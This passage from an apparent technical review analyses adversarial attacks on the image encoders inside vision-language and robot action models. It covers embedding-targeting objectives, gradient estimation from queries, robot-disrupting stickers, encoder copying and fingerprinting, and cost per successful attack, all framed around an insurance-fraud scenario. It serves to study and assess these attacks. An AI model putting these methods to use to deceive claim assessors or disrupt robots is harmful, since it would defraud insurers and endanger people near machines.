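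This test used one model and one deliberately far-fetched target, and a stronger method might have done better. The claimant also has an easier task, since a scratched bumper is much more like a wrecked car than a bed is like a coconut. The source image also mattered a great deal. Between 50% and 67% of the trucks and trains were susceptible, compared with none of the birds or beds. However, 16/255 is four times the claimant's budget, so a small change may not be enough to reach any embedding an attacker wants.

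An untargeted attack has much looser requirements. It only has to produce an embedding far from the original, in any direction, and an encoder's embedding space has a great many directions.

### Steering and disruption need different guarantees

The claimant wants a particular answer but will never match the wreck's embedding perfectly. To know that a close match is good enough, the claimant needs an upper bound on how much the output can differ when two embeddings are close. A saboteur who wants any wrong answer needs a lower bound, to be sure that a large change in the embedding will affect the reply. People often confuse these two requirements when they say that the language model "inherits" the encoder's errors.

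For the upper bound, let H(z) be the scores that the language model gives to every possible next word when the encoder outputs z and the instructions stay the same. H is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of embeddings,

‖H(z) − H(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

Suppose that for the photograph of the wreck, "severe" beats the runner-up by a margin m. The altered bumper has an embedding at distance d from the wreck's. "Severe" can then lose at most L · d, and the runner-up can gain at most L · d, so "severe" still wins whenever

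d < m / (2L)

The same reasoning applies to each later word of the reply. It also covers the three-pixel example, where d = 0 and the answers must be identical for any L.

The difficulty is finding a useful value for L. For a projector that is a single matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, σ_max, which anyone with the weights can compute. For a large language model, the guaranteed constant could be so large that the permitted distance is useless, and the claimant has no access to L or m anyway. The bound therefore explains why steering can work but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) restate the 2018 argument with suitable care, saying that close internal features make similar outputs likely, even after retraining. Defenders rely on the same inequality, because when an encoder's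 output barely changes, the language model has little change to respond to.

The lower bound is the one that Mei and colleagues prove. Imagine a projector that doubles the first number of an embedding and halves the second. A change of 0.2 in the first number comes out as 0.4, and the same change in the second comes out as 0.1. Changes in any other direction fall between these extremes. The factors 2 and 0.5 are the projector's largest and smallest singular values, and the general rule for a matrix W with at least as many outputs as inputs is

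σ_min · ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖W Δz‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖Δz‖

The projector converts each patch token separately. If the attack changes token i by Δzᵢ, the projected token changes by W Δzᵢ, and any constant that the projector adds cancels out. Squaring the left-hand inequality gives ‖W Δzᵢ‖² ≥ σ_min² · ‖Δzᵢ‖². Adding this up over all the tokens and taking the square root gives Proposition 1:

‖total projected change‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖total change in the patch tokens‖

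If σ_min is above zero, the projector cannot cancel out any change in the encoder's output. Mei and colleagues report a value of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of length 10 would reach the language model with a length of at least 5.97.

The proof assumes that the projector is linear and that W has full column rank, so any nonzero change in the input also changes the output. The single matrix in the first LLaVA can meet both conditions, since it produces more numbers per token than it receives. But LLaVA-1.5, the version used in the measurements, has a nonlinear step between its projector's two layers, so no single matrix describes the projector and 0.597 can't be a guarantee for all of it. A nonlinear step can map two different values to almost the same one, losing the difference between them. In practice, a lot does get through. The measured changes before and after the projector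 both grew as the budget increased.

For some other models, the rank condition fails. The projector in Qwen2.5-VL merges four patch tokens of 1,280 numbers each, 5,120 in total, into one token of 3,584. Even if the projector were linear, input changes in at least 1,536 independent directions would have no effect on its output, just as adding (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) does not change the embedding in the three-pixel example. An attacker's change is unlikely to lie entirely in those directions by accident, but the proof no longer rules it out.

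Proposition 1 also covers only what reaches the language model, not how the model uses it. Suppose the language model in the three-pixel example uses only the second number of the embedding. The attack that moved (0.7, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.8) then has no effect on the answer, even though the full change reached the language model.

### Models that register a change and ignore it

In practice, attackers need a language model that responds to large differences between embeddings but not to small ones. A model that ignores the image satisfies the fourth premise, since it treats all embeddings alike, but the attack still fails because the wreck and the scratched bumper would get the same reply anyway. Several papers from 2026 suggest that language models often don't respond to large differences between embeddings.

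Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question was about, such as the spoon in "Is there a spoon in the image?", and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Across six models and three perception tests, they hardly changed on 40% to 97% of samples. Zhang then took 83 samples on which one of the models, Qwen3-VL, was insensitive to the blur. A simple classifier trained on each model's encoder output could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's most likely next word changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the blur that the language model mostly didn't use.

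Zhang subtracts the second percentage from the first and reports a gap of more than 65 points on every model. This gap overstates the case, because guessing between blurred and clean would be right about half the time. The low figure for Qwen3-VL, 2%, also follows largely from how Zhang chose the samples. The other five models, whose top word changed on 6% to 11% of samples, are better evidence.

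A more important reservation is that blur only removes evidence from one region, whereas an attacker can push the whole embedding towards something else. When Zhang blurred entire images, the share of insensitive samples on Qwen3-VL dropped from about 42% to 6%. The findings therefore apply mainly to subtle, local changes, such as making one dent look deeper. They also suggest that the question matters as much as the model, since different models tended to ignore the image on the same samples. An assistant asked whether a claim photograph shows a car could answer "yes" from learned patterns alone, but it would find it harder to describe the damage without using the image.

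Mei and colleagues noticed something similar under a real attack, where the same disruption of the encoder harmed captions more than answers about images. When answering questions, the model gave slightly less attention to the image tokens than when captioning (0.08 against 0.10 on average) and more to the words of the instruction (0.47 against 0.35). They suggest this difference in attention as a possible explanation, but attention scores alone can't confirm it.

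*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines where the image loses its influence, using pairs of images that differ by an edit that changes the correct answer. Information about the answer was often readable in the middle layers of the language model, but the edit had little effect on the output until a sharp transition in the late layers. This pattern recurred across architectures. In one model, Qwen-3B, swapping internal states between the runs on the two images traced the transition to the attention step in layer 27. An attack can therefore succeed at the encoder, and even alter internal states in much of the language model, without changing the reply.

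The coconut experiment suggests that a language model may also counteract an attack. Arokiaraj and colleagues tracked how highly the model's internal states ranked the word "coconut" among 152,064 possible tokens. At the projector's output, the attack had raised the word's rank by an average of 5,724 places for susceptible photographs and 3,619 for resistant ones. By the last layer of the language model, the word was still 3,754 places above its rank for the unaltered photographs in the susceptible group, but 1,580 places below it in the resistant group. The researchers conclude that the language model, more than the encoder, determines whether an attack works.

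That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They sorted the photographs mainly by whether the first stage had succeeded. That stage attacked only the encoder, so the resistant group consists of the photographs on which the encoder attack worked least well, and a smaller shift at the projector is to be expected. With the word "A" already in place, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, altered or not, which looks like a measurement error. A model that describes pictures should not rank a word identically for a truck and a bird, yet they treat this rank as a fixed property of the model. They also acknowledge that their layer-by-layer results are correlations from a single model.

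Even with these doubts, the experiment shows a risk that the claimant can't assess from the encoder alone. Moving an embedding part of the way towards a wreck may produce part of the effect, none of it, or a reply that describes a "scratched bumper" even more firmly. The claimant can find out which only by testing the insurer's own language model, which they can do about twice a year.

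## Attacks by someone who has the encoder's weights

Researchers have built two kinds of attack for someone who has the encoder's weights. An untargeted attack changes an image so that its embedding moves away from the clean image's embedding, while a targeted attack moves it towards the embedding of a different image.

### Pushing away and pulling towards

Let x be the clean photograph and x′ the altered one. In VEAttack, the untargeted attack of Mei and colleagues, the attacker looks for the x′ within the budget whose patch tokens have the lowest cosine similarity to those of x:

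minimize cos( E(x′), E(x) )

For a targeted attack, Zini and colleagues choose a second image x\* and minimize the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings:

minimize MSE( E(x′), E(x\*) )

Their untargeted version maximizes the same error, measured from E(x).

The three-pixel encoder shows how the search works. Its output is (x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃), so the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has the embedding (0.7, 0.8). Suppose the attacker wants (0.9, 0.8). The first number is 0.2 too low and the second is right, so the attacker follows the gradient by raising x₁ and x₂ and leaving x₃ alone. Raising each by 0.05 changes the embedding to (0.8, 0.85). The first number is then 0.1 too low and the second 0.05 too high, so the attacker raises x₁ and x₂ by another 0.05 and lowers x₃ by the same amount, which gives (0.9, 0.85). The attacker needed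 only the encoder's formula and the target embedding, and didn't need to know how a language model would respond to either.

The same is true of a full-size system. The attacker first works out how the measure L changes with each number in the embedding, then carries the result back through the encoder. If L is the probability of a reply, the first part needs the weights of the language model and the projector, but if L is a distance between embeddings, a subtraction is enough. For the mean squared error over n numbers, the first part is

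2 · ( E(x′) − E(x\*) ) / n

An untargeted attack that starts from the clean image has no initial direction to move in, because the two embeddings are identical and subtracting them gives zero. Zini and colleagues avoid this by first adding random noise with a scale of one millionth of the brightness range.

### What an untargeted attack does to captions and answers

Mei and colleagues attacked the public encoder CLIP and tested the altered images on three systems that use it: OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. They attacked 500 random images per test but measured clean performance on the full test sets. For captions they used CIDEr, a score that rewards wording shared with several human captions of the same picture and can exceed 100. The averages over the three systems were:

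| Test | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| POPE (is a given object present?) | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

The captions lost nearly all their overlap with the human ones, even at the smaller budget. A low CIDEr score can mean either a fluent description of the wrong scene or gibberish, and claims staff would notice gibberish at once. ROUGE-L, another caption measure, is based on words that match in order, and it fell only from 56.6 to 30.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Mei and colleagues take this as a sign that the captions kept some of their structure.

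The question-answering scores are harder to interpret. A system can guess many answers in VQAv2 without seeing the picture, so part of the 36.3 may come from guessing. POPE asks yes-or-no questions and uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a balanced test, a system that always answers "yes" scores about 67. OpenFlamingo scored only 65.7 on clean images, so its fall to 59.6 is weak evidence. The two LLaVA systems provide stronger evidence because they fell from about 84 to between 43 and 45.

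The attacker doesn't need to know the question either. Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with APGD, a standard attack through the whole model, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. APGD images made to spoil answers to VQAv2 questions cut accuracy from 74.5 to 25.3, but the model still earned a caption score of 58.5 on the same images. With the VEAttack images, accuracy was 38.4 and the caption score was 7.1. APGD was therefore stronger on the task it was prepared for but much weaker on the other one. For the insurer, keeping the instructions private or rewriting them every month offers little protection against a saboteur who has the encoder.

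### Why the patch tokens are a better target than the class token

Several earlier attacks targeted the class token, although vision-language models usually read the patch tokens. When Mei and colleagues attacked only the class token at 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score was 25.5, compared with 7.1 when they attacked only the patch tokens. The score was 10.5 when they attacked both, so including the class token made the attack slightly less effective.

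Their Proposition 2 offers an explanation. If an attack changes the class token by some amount, the patch tokens taken together change by at most about 3/√n of that amount, where n is the number of patches. This limit is about 19% with 256 patches and 12.5% with the 576 patches of a 336-pixel image.

The proof follows a single attention layer, in which every token becomes itself plus a weighted average of all the tokens.

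1. Assume that the weights are nearly equal, so each token contributes about 1/(n + 1) of the average.
2. Trace a change in the class token back to the layer's inputs. Most of it falls on the class token's own input, which the layer carries straight over. Each patch token receives only about 1/(n + 1) of it.
3. Run the layer forwards with these altered inputs. Each patch token picks up about 1/(n + 1) from the altered class token and about as much from all the patches together. It also keeps its own change, for a total of about 3/(n + 1).
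4. Combine n changes of this size by squaring, adding and taking the square root. The result is √n · 3/(n + 1), or roughly 3/√n.

The 3 in the numerator comes from the expression 2σ + σ², where σ is how much the layer stretches tokens before averaging them. The expression equals 3 when σ is 1. Mei and colleagues measured a σ of 1.23 in the last layer, which raises the numerator to about 4 and the limit for 256 patches to 25%. This is still far below the effect of a direct attack.

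A more serious weakness of the proof is that the class token starts as the same fixed vector for every image. An attacker who can change only pixels can't alter that starting vector, so any later change in the class token must come from the patches. Yet the proof attributes most of the change to a route whose starting point the attacker can't alter. Mei and colleagues cover the earlier layers by assuming that a change keeps its size from one layer to the next. Proposition 2 is therefore a plausible explanation of the measurements, but it doesn't guarantee that the patch tokens are always the better target. In one of their tests, on MiniGPT-4 with a different encoder and a budget of 8/255, a class-token attack cut the caption score to 5.4, while VEAttack cut it only to 10.0.

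The choice of distance measure matters at least as much as the choice of tokens. Under VEAttack, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 7.1 with cosine similarity but 39.6 when Mei and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead, which made the attack much weaker. They suggest that Euclidean distance may concentrate the change in a few dimensions that barely affect the projector's output. An encoder-only attack may therefore fail because its objective was poor, even when the system is vulnerable.

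### What the language model's weights would add

Ensemble, the strongest whole-model attack in the comparison, shows what an attacker gives up by ignoring the language model. All figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the hours are the time taken to attack the full COCO set.

| Attack | Weights needed | COCO score left | TextVQA accuracy left | Hours on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack, ε = 4/255 | Encoder | 7.1 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
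| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.5 |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 |

Ensemble did more damage than VEAttack but took about five times as long. Mei and colleagues claim an eightfold saving, but that figure uses a version of VEAttack with twice the budget and half the steps. They also estimated the times for the whole-model attacks from smaller subsets. The difference between caption scores of 3.1 and 7.1 doesn't matter to the user, since captions at either score are useless. The difference on TextVQA matters more, because the system still answered one question in ten correctly after VEAttack.

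Mei and colleagues then added the language model's internal states to VEAttack's objective. At 4/255, the caption score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, while the running time rose from about 50 minutes to more than three hours. Much of Ensemble's advantage may come from also using the correct answers, which this extended attack does not use.

The memory savings matter more to an attacker with ordinary equipment. On a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, Zini and colleagues needed 13% to 16% of the memory for the encoder alone (10 to 13 GB, which fits on a good gaming card) and 44% to 47% for the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, their attack took about 100 seconds per image, while optimizing through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

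Using a larger language model with the same encoder greatly increases the compute needed for an attack on the whole model, but not for an attack that uses only the encoder. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, uses the same encoder in its smallest version, where it makes up 18% of the parameters, and in its 72-billion-parameter version, where it makes up 0.9%.

### Steering four open systems

Zini and colleagues tested both goals on systems from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-VL-3B), IBM (Granite-Vision-3.2-2B), Apple (FastVLM-7B) and Microsoft (Phi-3.5-Vision). They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and randomly assigned each another photograph as its target. After 50 attack steps, they asked each system for a one-sentence description of the image. A separate language model then judged whether two descriptions had the same main idea, object or action.

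| System | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

These budgets are large. A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255, three times what the claimant may use, and 0.20 is 51/255, a fifth of the brightness range. Zini and colleagues describe the alterations as imperceptible, which is hard to believe when they can be that large.

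Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every system, while targeted success never exceeded 47%. Most of this gap comes from the looser requirements of an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks were also harder because images were paired with targets at random, so an attack might have to make the system interpret a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

A careful fraudster could search thousands of photographs of wrecks for the one whose embedding is already closest to the scratched bumper's, rather than choose a target at random. The attack would probably work better if the car filled the same part of the frame in both photographs, because the error compares the two embeddings position by position. But the fraudster's budget is much smaller than any in the table, so these rates could be too low or too high for the insurance case.

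Sabotage is easier than fraud for an attacker who has the encoder's weights. A saboteur can expect most altered images to cause a wrong description. A fraudster needs a particular wrong description and has to find the photographs that produce it. They could test altered photographs on an open system with the same encoder and discard those that fail, but the target's private language model might still respond differently.

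#### Can the judge be trusted?

A language model judged whether each attack in the table succeeded, and it may be wrong in either direction. For the untargeted attack, two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can differ. One might mention a dog and the other a meadow, and a strict judge would count that as a successful attack. Running the same test on unaltered images, or on images with random noise, would show how often the judge reports a difference when there is no attack, but Zini and colleagues give no such baseline.

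The missing figure, the share of harmless pairs that the judge called different, would have to be close to 100% to produce these results without a working attack. If it were 50%, an observed success rate of 93% would mean a true rate of 86%, because the judge would wrongly count half of the remaining 14% as successes. Mei and colleagues' caption scores, which come from comparison with human captions, also make it unlikely that the attack doesn't work.

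In the targeted attacks, the judge accepted only about 2% of Phi-3.5's descriptions as matches for the target, so it rarely treats unrelated descriptions as alike. If judging errors explain Granite-Vision's 47% match rate, they must be of a different kind, such as accepting vague descriptions that fit many targets. The judge, Granite-4.0-micro, also comes from the same family as the system that was easiest to steer. There is no evidence that this affected the outcome, but a second judge from another developer would have been an easy precaution.

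#### Why does Phi-3.5 resist?

Phi-3.5 is no more robust than Qwen2.5-VL against attacks that accept any wrong description, so its encoder clearly responds to small changes. Zini and colleagues mention a known trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but they did not test what made Phi-3.5 so hard to steer toward a particular description.

Their search may have missed stronger attacks. Every image allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. Yet the success rate on Phi-3.5 fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. That drop is tiny, but the lack of improvement across a fourfold increase in budget suggests that something else limited the attack. Fifty steps may have been too few. The mean squared error is also closely related to Euclidean distance, which worked badly for Mei and colleagues, although their comparison covered only untargeted attacks.

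The attack may also have matched the wrong encoder output. Some systems expose the encoder's intermediate layers and others only a final embedding, so Zini and colleagues had to adapt their method to each system. If they matched an output that Phi-3.5's language model doesn't read directly, a large disturbance could still affect the reply even though precise steering failed. A third possible explanation is that the language model itself resists a partial shift towards the target, as Arokiaraj and colleagues proposed after their coconut experiment.

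Two tests would help to tell these explanations apart. The first is to measure how close the altered images came to their targets' embeddings. If they remained far away, the attack failed because its search didn't find a close match. If they came close, the second test is to put the target's exact embedding into Phi-3.5 at the point the attack tried to match. If the system still describes the original photograph, it relies on something other than that embedding. Until someone runs these tests, developers have no good reason to choose Phi-3.5 for its security.

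### Robots that act on what the encoder reports

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and outputs movements for a robot arm. OpenVLA, an open model that researchers often attack, connects two public encoders to a projector and a language model, so the argument about shared encoders applies to it too.

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the untargeted objective against OpenVLA. They measured cosine similarity after the projector, so their attacker needs the projector's weights as well as the encoders'. In LIBERO, a simulator for robot tasks, the arm failed 23.5% of the time without interference and 25.2% with random noise of up to 4/255. Four attack steps at the same budget raised the failure rate to 90.7%, and six raised it to 100%. The noise baseline makes this result easier to interpret than the one from Zini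 and colleagues, because it shows that random changes within the same limit had almost no effect.

The attack computes a new alteration for every frame, so the attacker must control the link between the camera and the model. Anyone with that much control could send the robot an old recording instead. Each step of the attack takes 0.06 seconds and applies to a single frame, while a rival whole-model method takes about 15 hours to produce one sticker that works in frame after frame. Zhang and colleagues stress the difference in speed, but the two times are not directly comparable.

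Stickers are the more realistic threat to a robot, since an attacker can leave one on a table. The papers call them adversarial patches. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed one that covers 5% of the image. It moves the patch tokens away from their clean values and disturbs their similarity to the words of the instruction. The attacker therefore needs the encoder, the projector and the vectors that represent those words, but not the rest of the language model. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the failure rates were:

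| Robot model | Cameras | No sticker | Random sticker | Attack sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 2 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

A random sticker nearly doubled OpenVLA's failures, so part of the damage comes from having any bright square in view. Xu and colleagues suspect that a second camera helps, although the three models differ in other ways. They gave each camera a separate sticker, but a real sticker would appear in both views from different angles, and they acknowledge that their method can't yet account for this.

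Many of these stickers end up looking like parts of a robot arm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that a sticker optimized only to cause wrong movements produced strong robot-like features at its location in the encoder's output. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately optimized a sticker to imitate a robot arm's features and suppress those of the real arm, so that the model plans its movements from the wrong starting point. On one version of OpenVLA, an ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate from 16% to 66%, and the optimized sticker raised it to 100%. On models that Fu and colleagues had not used to make the sticker, the failure rate ranged from 12% to 100%.

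All three attacks on encoder features have succeeded only in simulation. Fu and colleagues made some stickers from photographs of real robot scenes, but they tested those in simulation too, using LIBERO. An attack described as "physical" in a paper's title may also be simulated. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) inserts its "physical" sticker into simulated camera views with correct perspective and occlusion, and optimizes the sticker through a complete robot model.

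*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports lower success rates on real robots, but its attack also targets the smoothness of the robot's movements, so it doesn't test what an attacker could do with the encoder's weights alone. To steer a robot towards a chosen action, the attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) needs either the whole model's gradients or its predicted actions. A printed sticker must also work despite glare, poor colour reproduction and changes in viewing angle, so the 100% failure rates from LIBERO are weak evidence of how often a sticker made using only the encoder would stop a robot in a warehouse.

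## Attacks by someone who can only query the encoder

An attacker who can only query an embedding endpoint, such as the insurer's photo search, has to use those queries to work out how to change a photograph. The claimant's limit of two claims a year doesn't apply to searches, so this attacker can run thousands of queries on one photograph before filing a claim with it.

### Finding a direction from small changes

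Take the three-pixel encoder again, but suppose that the attacker doesn't know its formula. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has the embedding (0.7, 0.8), and the attacker wants (0.9, 0.8). The squared distance between the two, L, is 0.04. When the attacker raises x₁ by 0.01, L falls to 0.0361, and when they lower it by 0.01, L rises to 0.0441. The slope for x₁ is therefore

(0.0361 − 0.0441) / 0.02 = −0.4

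The same test gives −0.4 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. After six queries, the attacker knows to raise x₁ and x₂ and leave x₃ unchanged. Someone with the weights would get the same direction from the gradient.

Two queries per colour value is too many for a real image. At the input size of LLaVA-1.5, a single step would take 677,376 queries. Attackers therefore change all the values at once, in random directions. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, used a standard estimate of this kind:

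gradient ≈ (n / S) · Σₛ uₛ · [ L(x + h·uₛ) − L(x − h·uₛ) ] / (2h)

Here n is the number of colour values, S is the number of random directions, uₛ is one of those directions (with length 1) and h is the size of the trial change. The fraction is the slope of L along one direction. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging the results gives a vector that points roughly along the true gradient but is n times too short, so the formula multiplies by n.

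Fu and colleagues ran 100 steps with 100 directions per step, for a total of 20,000 queries per image. Their images had 12,288 colour values, so 100 directions gave only a crude estimate of each gradient. They also let the images look like noise, which makes the search easier than it would be within a perturbation budget.

An attack can also work without estimating the gradient. Square Attack, a common random search method, changes a random square of pixels, queries the model and keeps the change only if L improves.

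### How much one reply reveals

An embedding gives the attacker more information per query than a distance or a label. Suppose the attacker raises pixel x₁ by 0.01 and the embedding changes from (0.70, 0.80) to (0.71, 0.80). The attacker learns that raising x₁ raises the first number by the same amount and doesn't affect the second. If the encoder is linear, one more trial for each of the other pixels reveals its whole formula, and the attacker can then calculate the best change towards any target without another query. If the service returned only the distance to one target, the same trials would be useless for a different target. Real encoders aren't linear, so these results hold only for images close to the one tested.

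An embedding can also hold more information than a label. A label from a list of 1,000 carries at most 10 bits, while an embedding of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 16,384 bits, although much of that is redundant.

An embedding can contain much more than the general topic of its input. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a trained attack model tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from embeddings produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, correcting its guess up to five times. It recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from minor formatting. These rates are for text and don't carry over to photographs.

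### From open encoders to Amazon's Titan

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that queries alone can steer an encoder towards a chosen target. The researchers attacked three encoders that place images and text in one embedding space. Two of them, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, have public weights, which the query attack did not use. The third was Titan, a commercial Amazon product whose weights and design are secret.

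They took photographs from ImageNet and gave each one a random wrong label as its target. An attack succeeded if the altered photograph's embedding was closer to the target label's than to any other label's. The budget was 16/255, four times the claimant's, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. They used Square Attack with this measure:

L = −s(x′, y\*) + log Σ exp s(x′, y)

where s is cosine similarity, y\* is the target label and the sum covers the other labels. The first term rewards closeness to the target, and the second penalizes closeness to anything else. (Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the logarithm, but that would reward closeness to the other labels, contrary to their description.)

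| Encoder | Starting image | Images tested | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Clean | 100 | 98% | 18,942 |
| AudioCLIP | Clean | 100 | 100% | 4,112 |
| Titan | Clean | 50 | 30% | 20,919 |
| Titan | Already altered using public encoders | 50 | 42% | 18,019 |

Only 3% of the images made on public encoders fooled Titan without any queries. The search succeeded 42% of the time when it started from these images and 30% of the time when it started from clean photographs. That is 21 of 50 images compared with 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The 3% may come from a different sample, since 3% of 50 isn't a whole number of images, but most of the successes still depended on queries.

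The test was fairly easy to pass, and Zhang and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the target label was the closest. On ImageBind, the altered photographs reached an average similarity of 0.26 to their targets, compared with 0.29 between an ordinary photograph and its correct label, and 0.96 for an attacker with the weights. When Zhang and colleagues passed these embeddings to an image generator, a classifier did not recognize the target as the main subject of any generated picture. Running the full 100,000 queries raised the similarity to 0.37 and the generator's success rate to 38%, compared with 64% for an attacker with the weights. The insurer's assistant has to describe the damage in words, so an embedding that barely passes a labelling test may not be enough to mislead it.

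The result also depends on the attacker knowing the exact wording of the labels. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) repeated the attack at the same budget but tested the images against descriptions the attacker had not used. On ImageBind, the attack succeeded 33% of the time after 10,000 queries and 60% after 20,000. When the task was matching photographs with unseen captions, it succeeded only 12% of the time after 20,000 queries. Aiming at many captions of the same idea instead of one raised that rate to 42%. A claimant could similarly aim at the average embedding of many photographs of wrecks.

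### The price of one altered photograph

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the query-only attack on Titan at $125.51 per 100 images, or about $1.26 each. Amazon charged $0.00006 per image at the time, so this corresponds to about 20,900 queries:

$1.2551 / $0.00006 ≈ 20,900

The version that started from altered images cost $1.08 per image.

These figures probably understate what a successful attack costs. The query-only attack failed on 70% of the images. If those attempts had all run to the limit of 100,000 queries, they alone would have brought the average to 70,000, so the reported average of 20,919 must either leave out the failures or include attempts that stopped early. If the failures did run to the limit, they cost $6 each, and there were about 2.3 of them per success. The total cost per success was then about $15, or about $9 with the better starting images.

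Either amount is tiny compared with a car insurance claim. Google's embedding service charged $0.0025 per image, about 42 times as much as Amazon's. If Google's encoder were as easy to fool as Titan, a success would cost roughly $640, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. A fraudster might pay that for a large claim, but probably not for a small one such as a scratched bumper.

### Copying the encoder

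The attacker can also use queries to train a copy of the encoder. They submit a large set of ordinary photographs, record the embeddings and train their own network to produce the same outputs. They can then use the copy's weights and gradients to alter as many photographs as they like without further queries.

*StolenEncoder* (2022) tested this on three real encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, one that Google trained on ImageNet, and a commercial one from Clarifai. In one test, a copy made with 1,500 queries, which would cost nine cents at Titan's price, supported a classifier with 77.7% accuracy. Classifiers built on encoders that the attacker trained without queries reached between 66% and 71%.

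*Can't Steal?* (2022) found that the training method greatly affects how closely a copy matches the original encoder. Its contrastive method, which resembles CLIP's training, teaches the copy to embed each photograph close to the original's embedding of the same photograph and far from the original's embeddings of other photographs. In one test, the attacker copied an encoder trained on one set of small images by querying it with another set. Classifiers built on the copy and the original agreed on 84.1% of test images, compared with 47.9% for a conventional copying method.

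Researchers have also copied commercial text encoders. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained small public language models to imitate embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, using only texts and the vectors the companies' services returned for them.

Copying an encoder can take far fewer queries than altering one photograph by random search, but the two results are hard to compare because the copying tests measured how well a copy performs on ordinary inputs. Two encoders can agree on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to small, carefully chosen changes, so an adversarial image that fools the copy may not fool the original. A copy is probably a better substitute than a randomly downloaded encoder, but its value to the attacker depends on how well adversarial images transfer from it to the original.

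### Identifying the encoder inside a closed product

If the insurer has secretly used a public encoder, the attacker can identify it instead of copying it. The 2018 attack on student networks included a way to do this, but it required the target's scores. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs only the winning label.

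For each candidate encoder, the attacker starts with a real photograph and a plain grey image. They alter the grey image, without limit, until the candidate gives both images nearly the same embedding. A different encoder would probably still give them different embeddings. The attacker then submits both images to the target and checks whether they get the same label. After testing many pairs per candidate, the attacker picks the candidate with the largest share of matches, or none if every share is below a set threshold. The pairs are prepared offline and can be reused against other targets. Chen and colleagues report high accuracy with few queries. The method works less well when the target has only a few possible labels, because two unrelated images then often get the same label by chance.

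Fu and colleagues used the same idea on newer encoders and extended it to a vision-language model. They assumed the attacker could only query the candidates, so they had to estimate gradients. Preparing 50 images for one candidate took a million queries, or about $100 at the highest price they found. An attacker who downloads a public candidate can compute its gradients directly, without paying for those queries.

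They correctly identified the encoder in 16 of 18 image classifiers and got no answer for the other two. They also tested six of the classifiers with the correct encoder missing from the list of candidates, and wrongly identified another encoder once. In some of the 16 successes, the evidence was weak. Their rule picks a candidate whose score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all the candidates. When only one of six candidates has any matches, its score is 2.04 standard deviations above the average, however few matches it has. For a food classifier built on CLIP, the identification rested on one matching image out of 50.

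To test LLaVA-1.5-13B, Fu and colleagues asked it to rate how similar the two images in each pair were. The pairs for its actual encoder, a version of CLIP, had an average rating of 0.73, while those for the other six candidates averaged between 0.57 and 0.66. This passed the threshold, at 1.88 standard deviations. They then used the public CLIP weights to alter images so that LLaVA read false health information in what looked to a person like a harmless mosaic, though they show only two examples.

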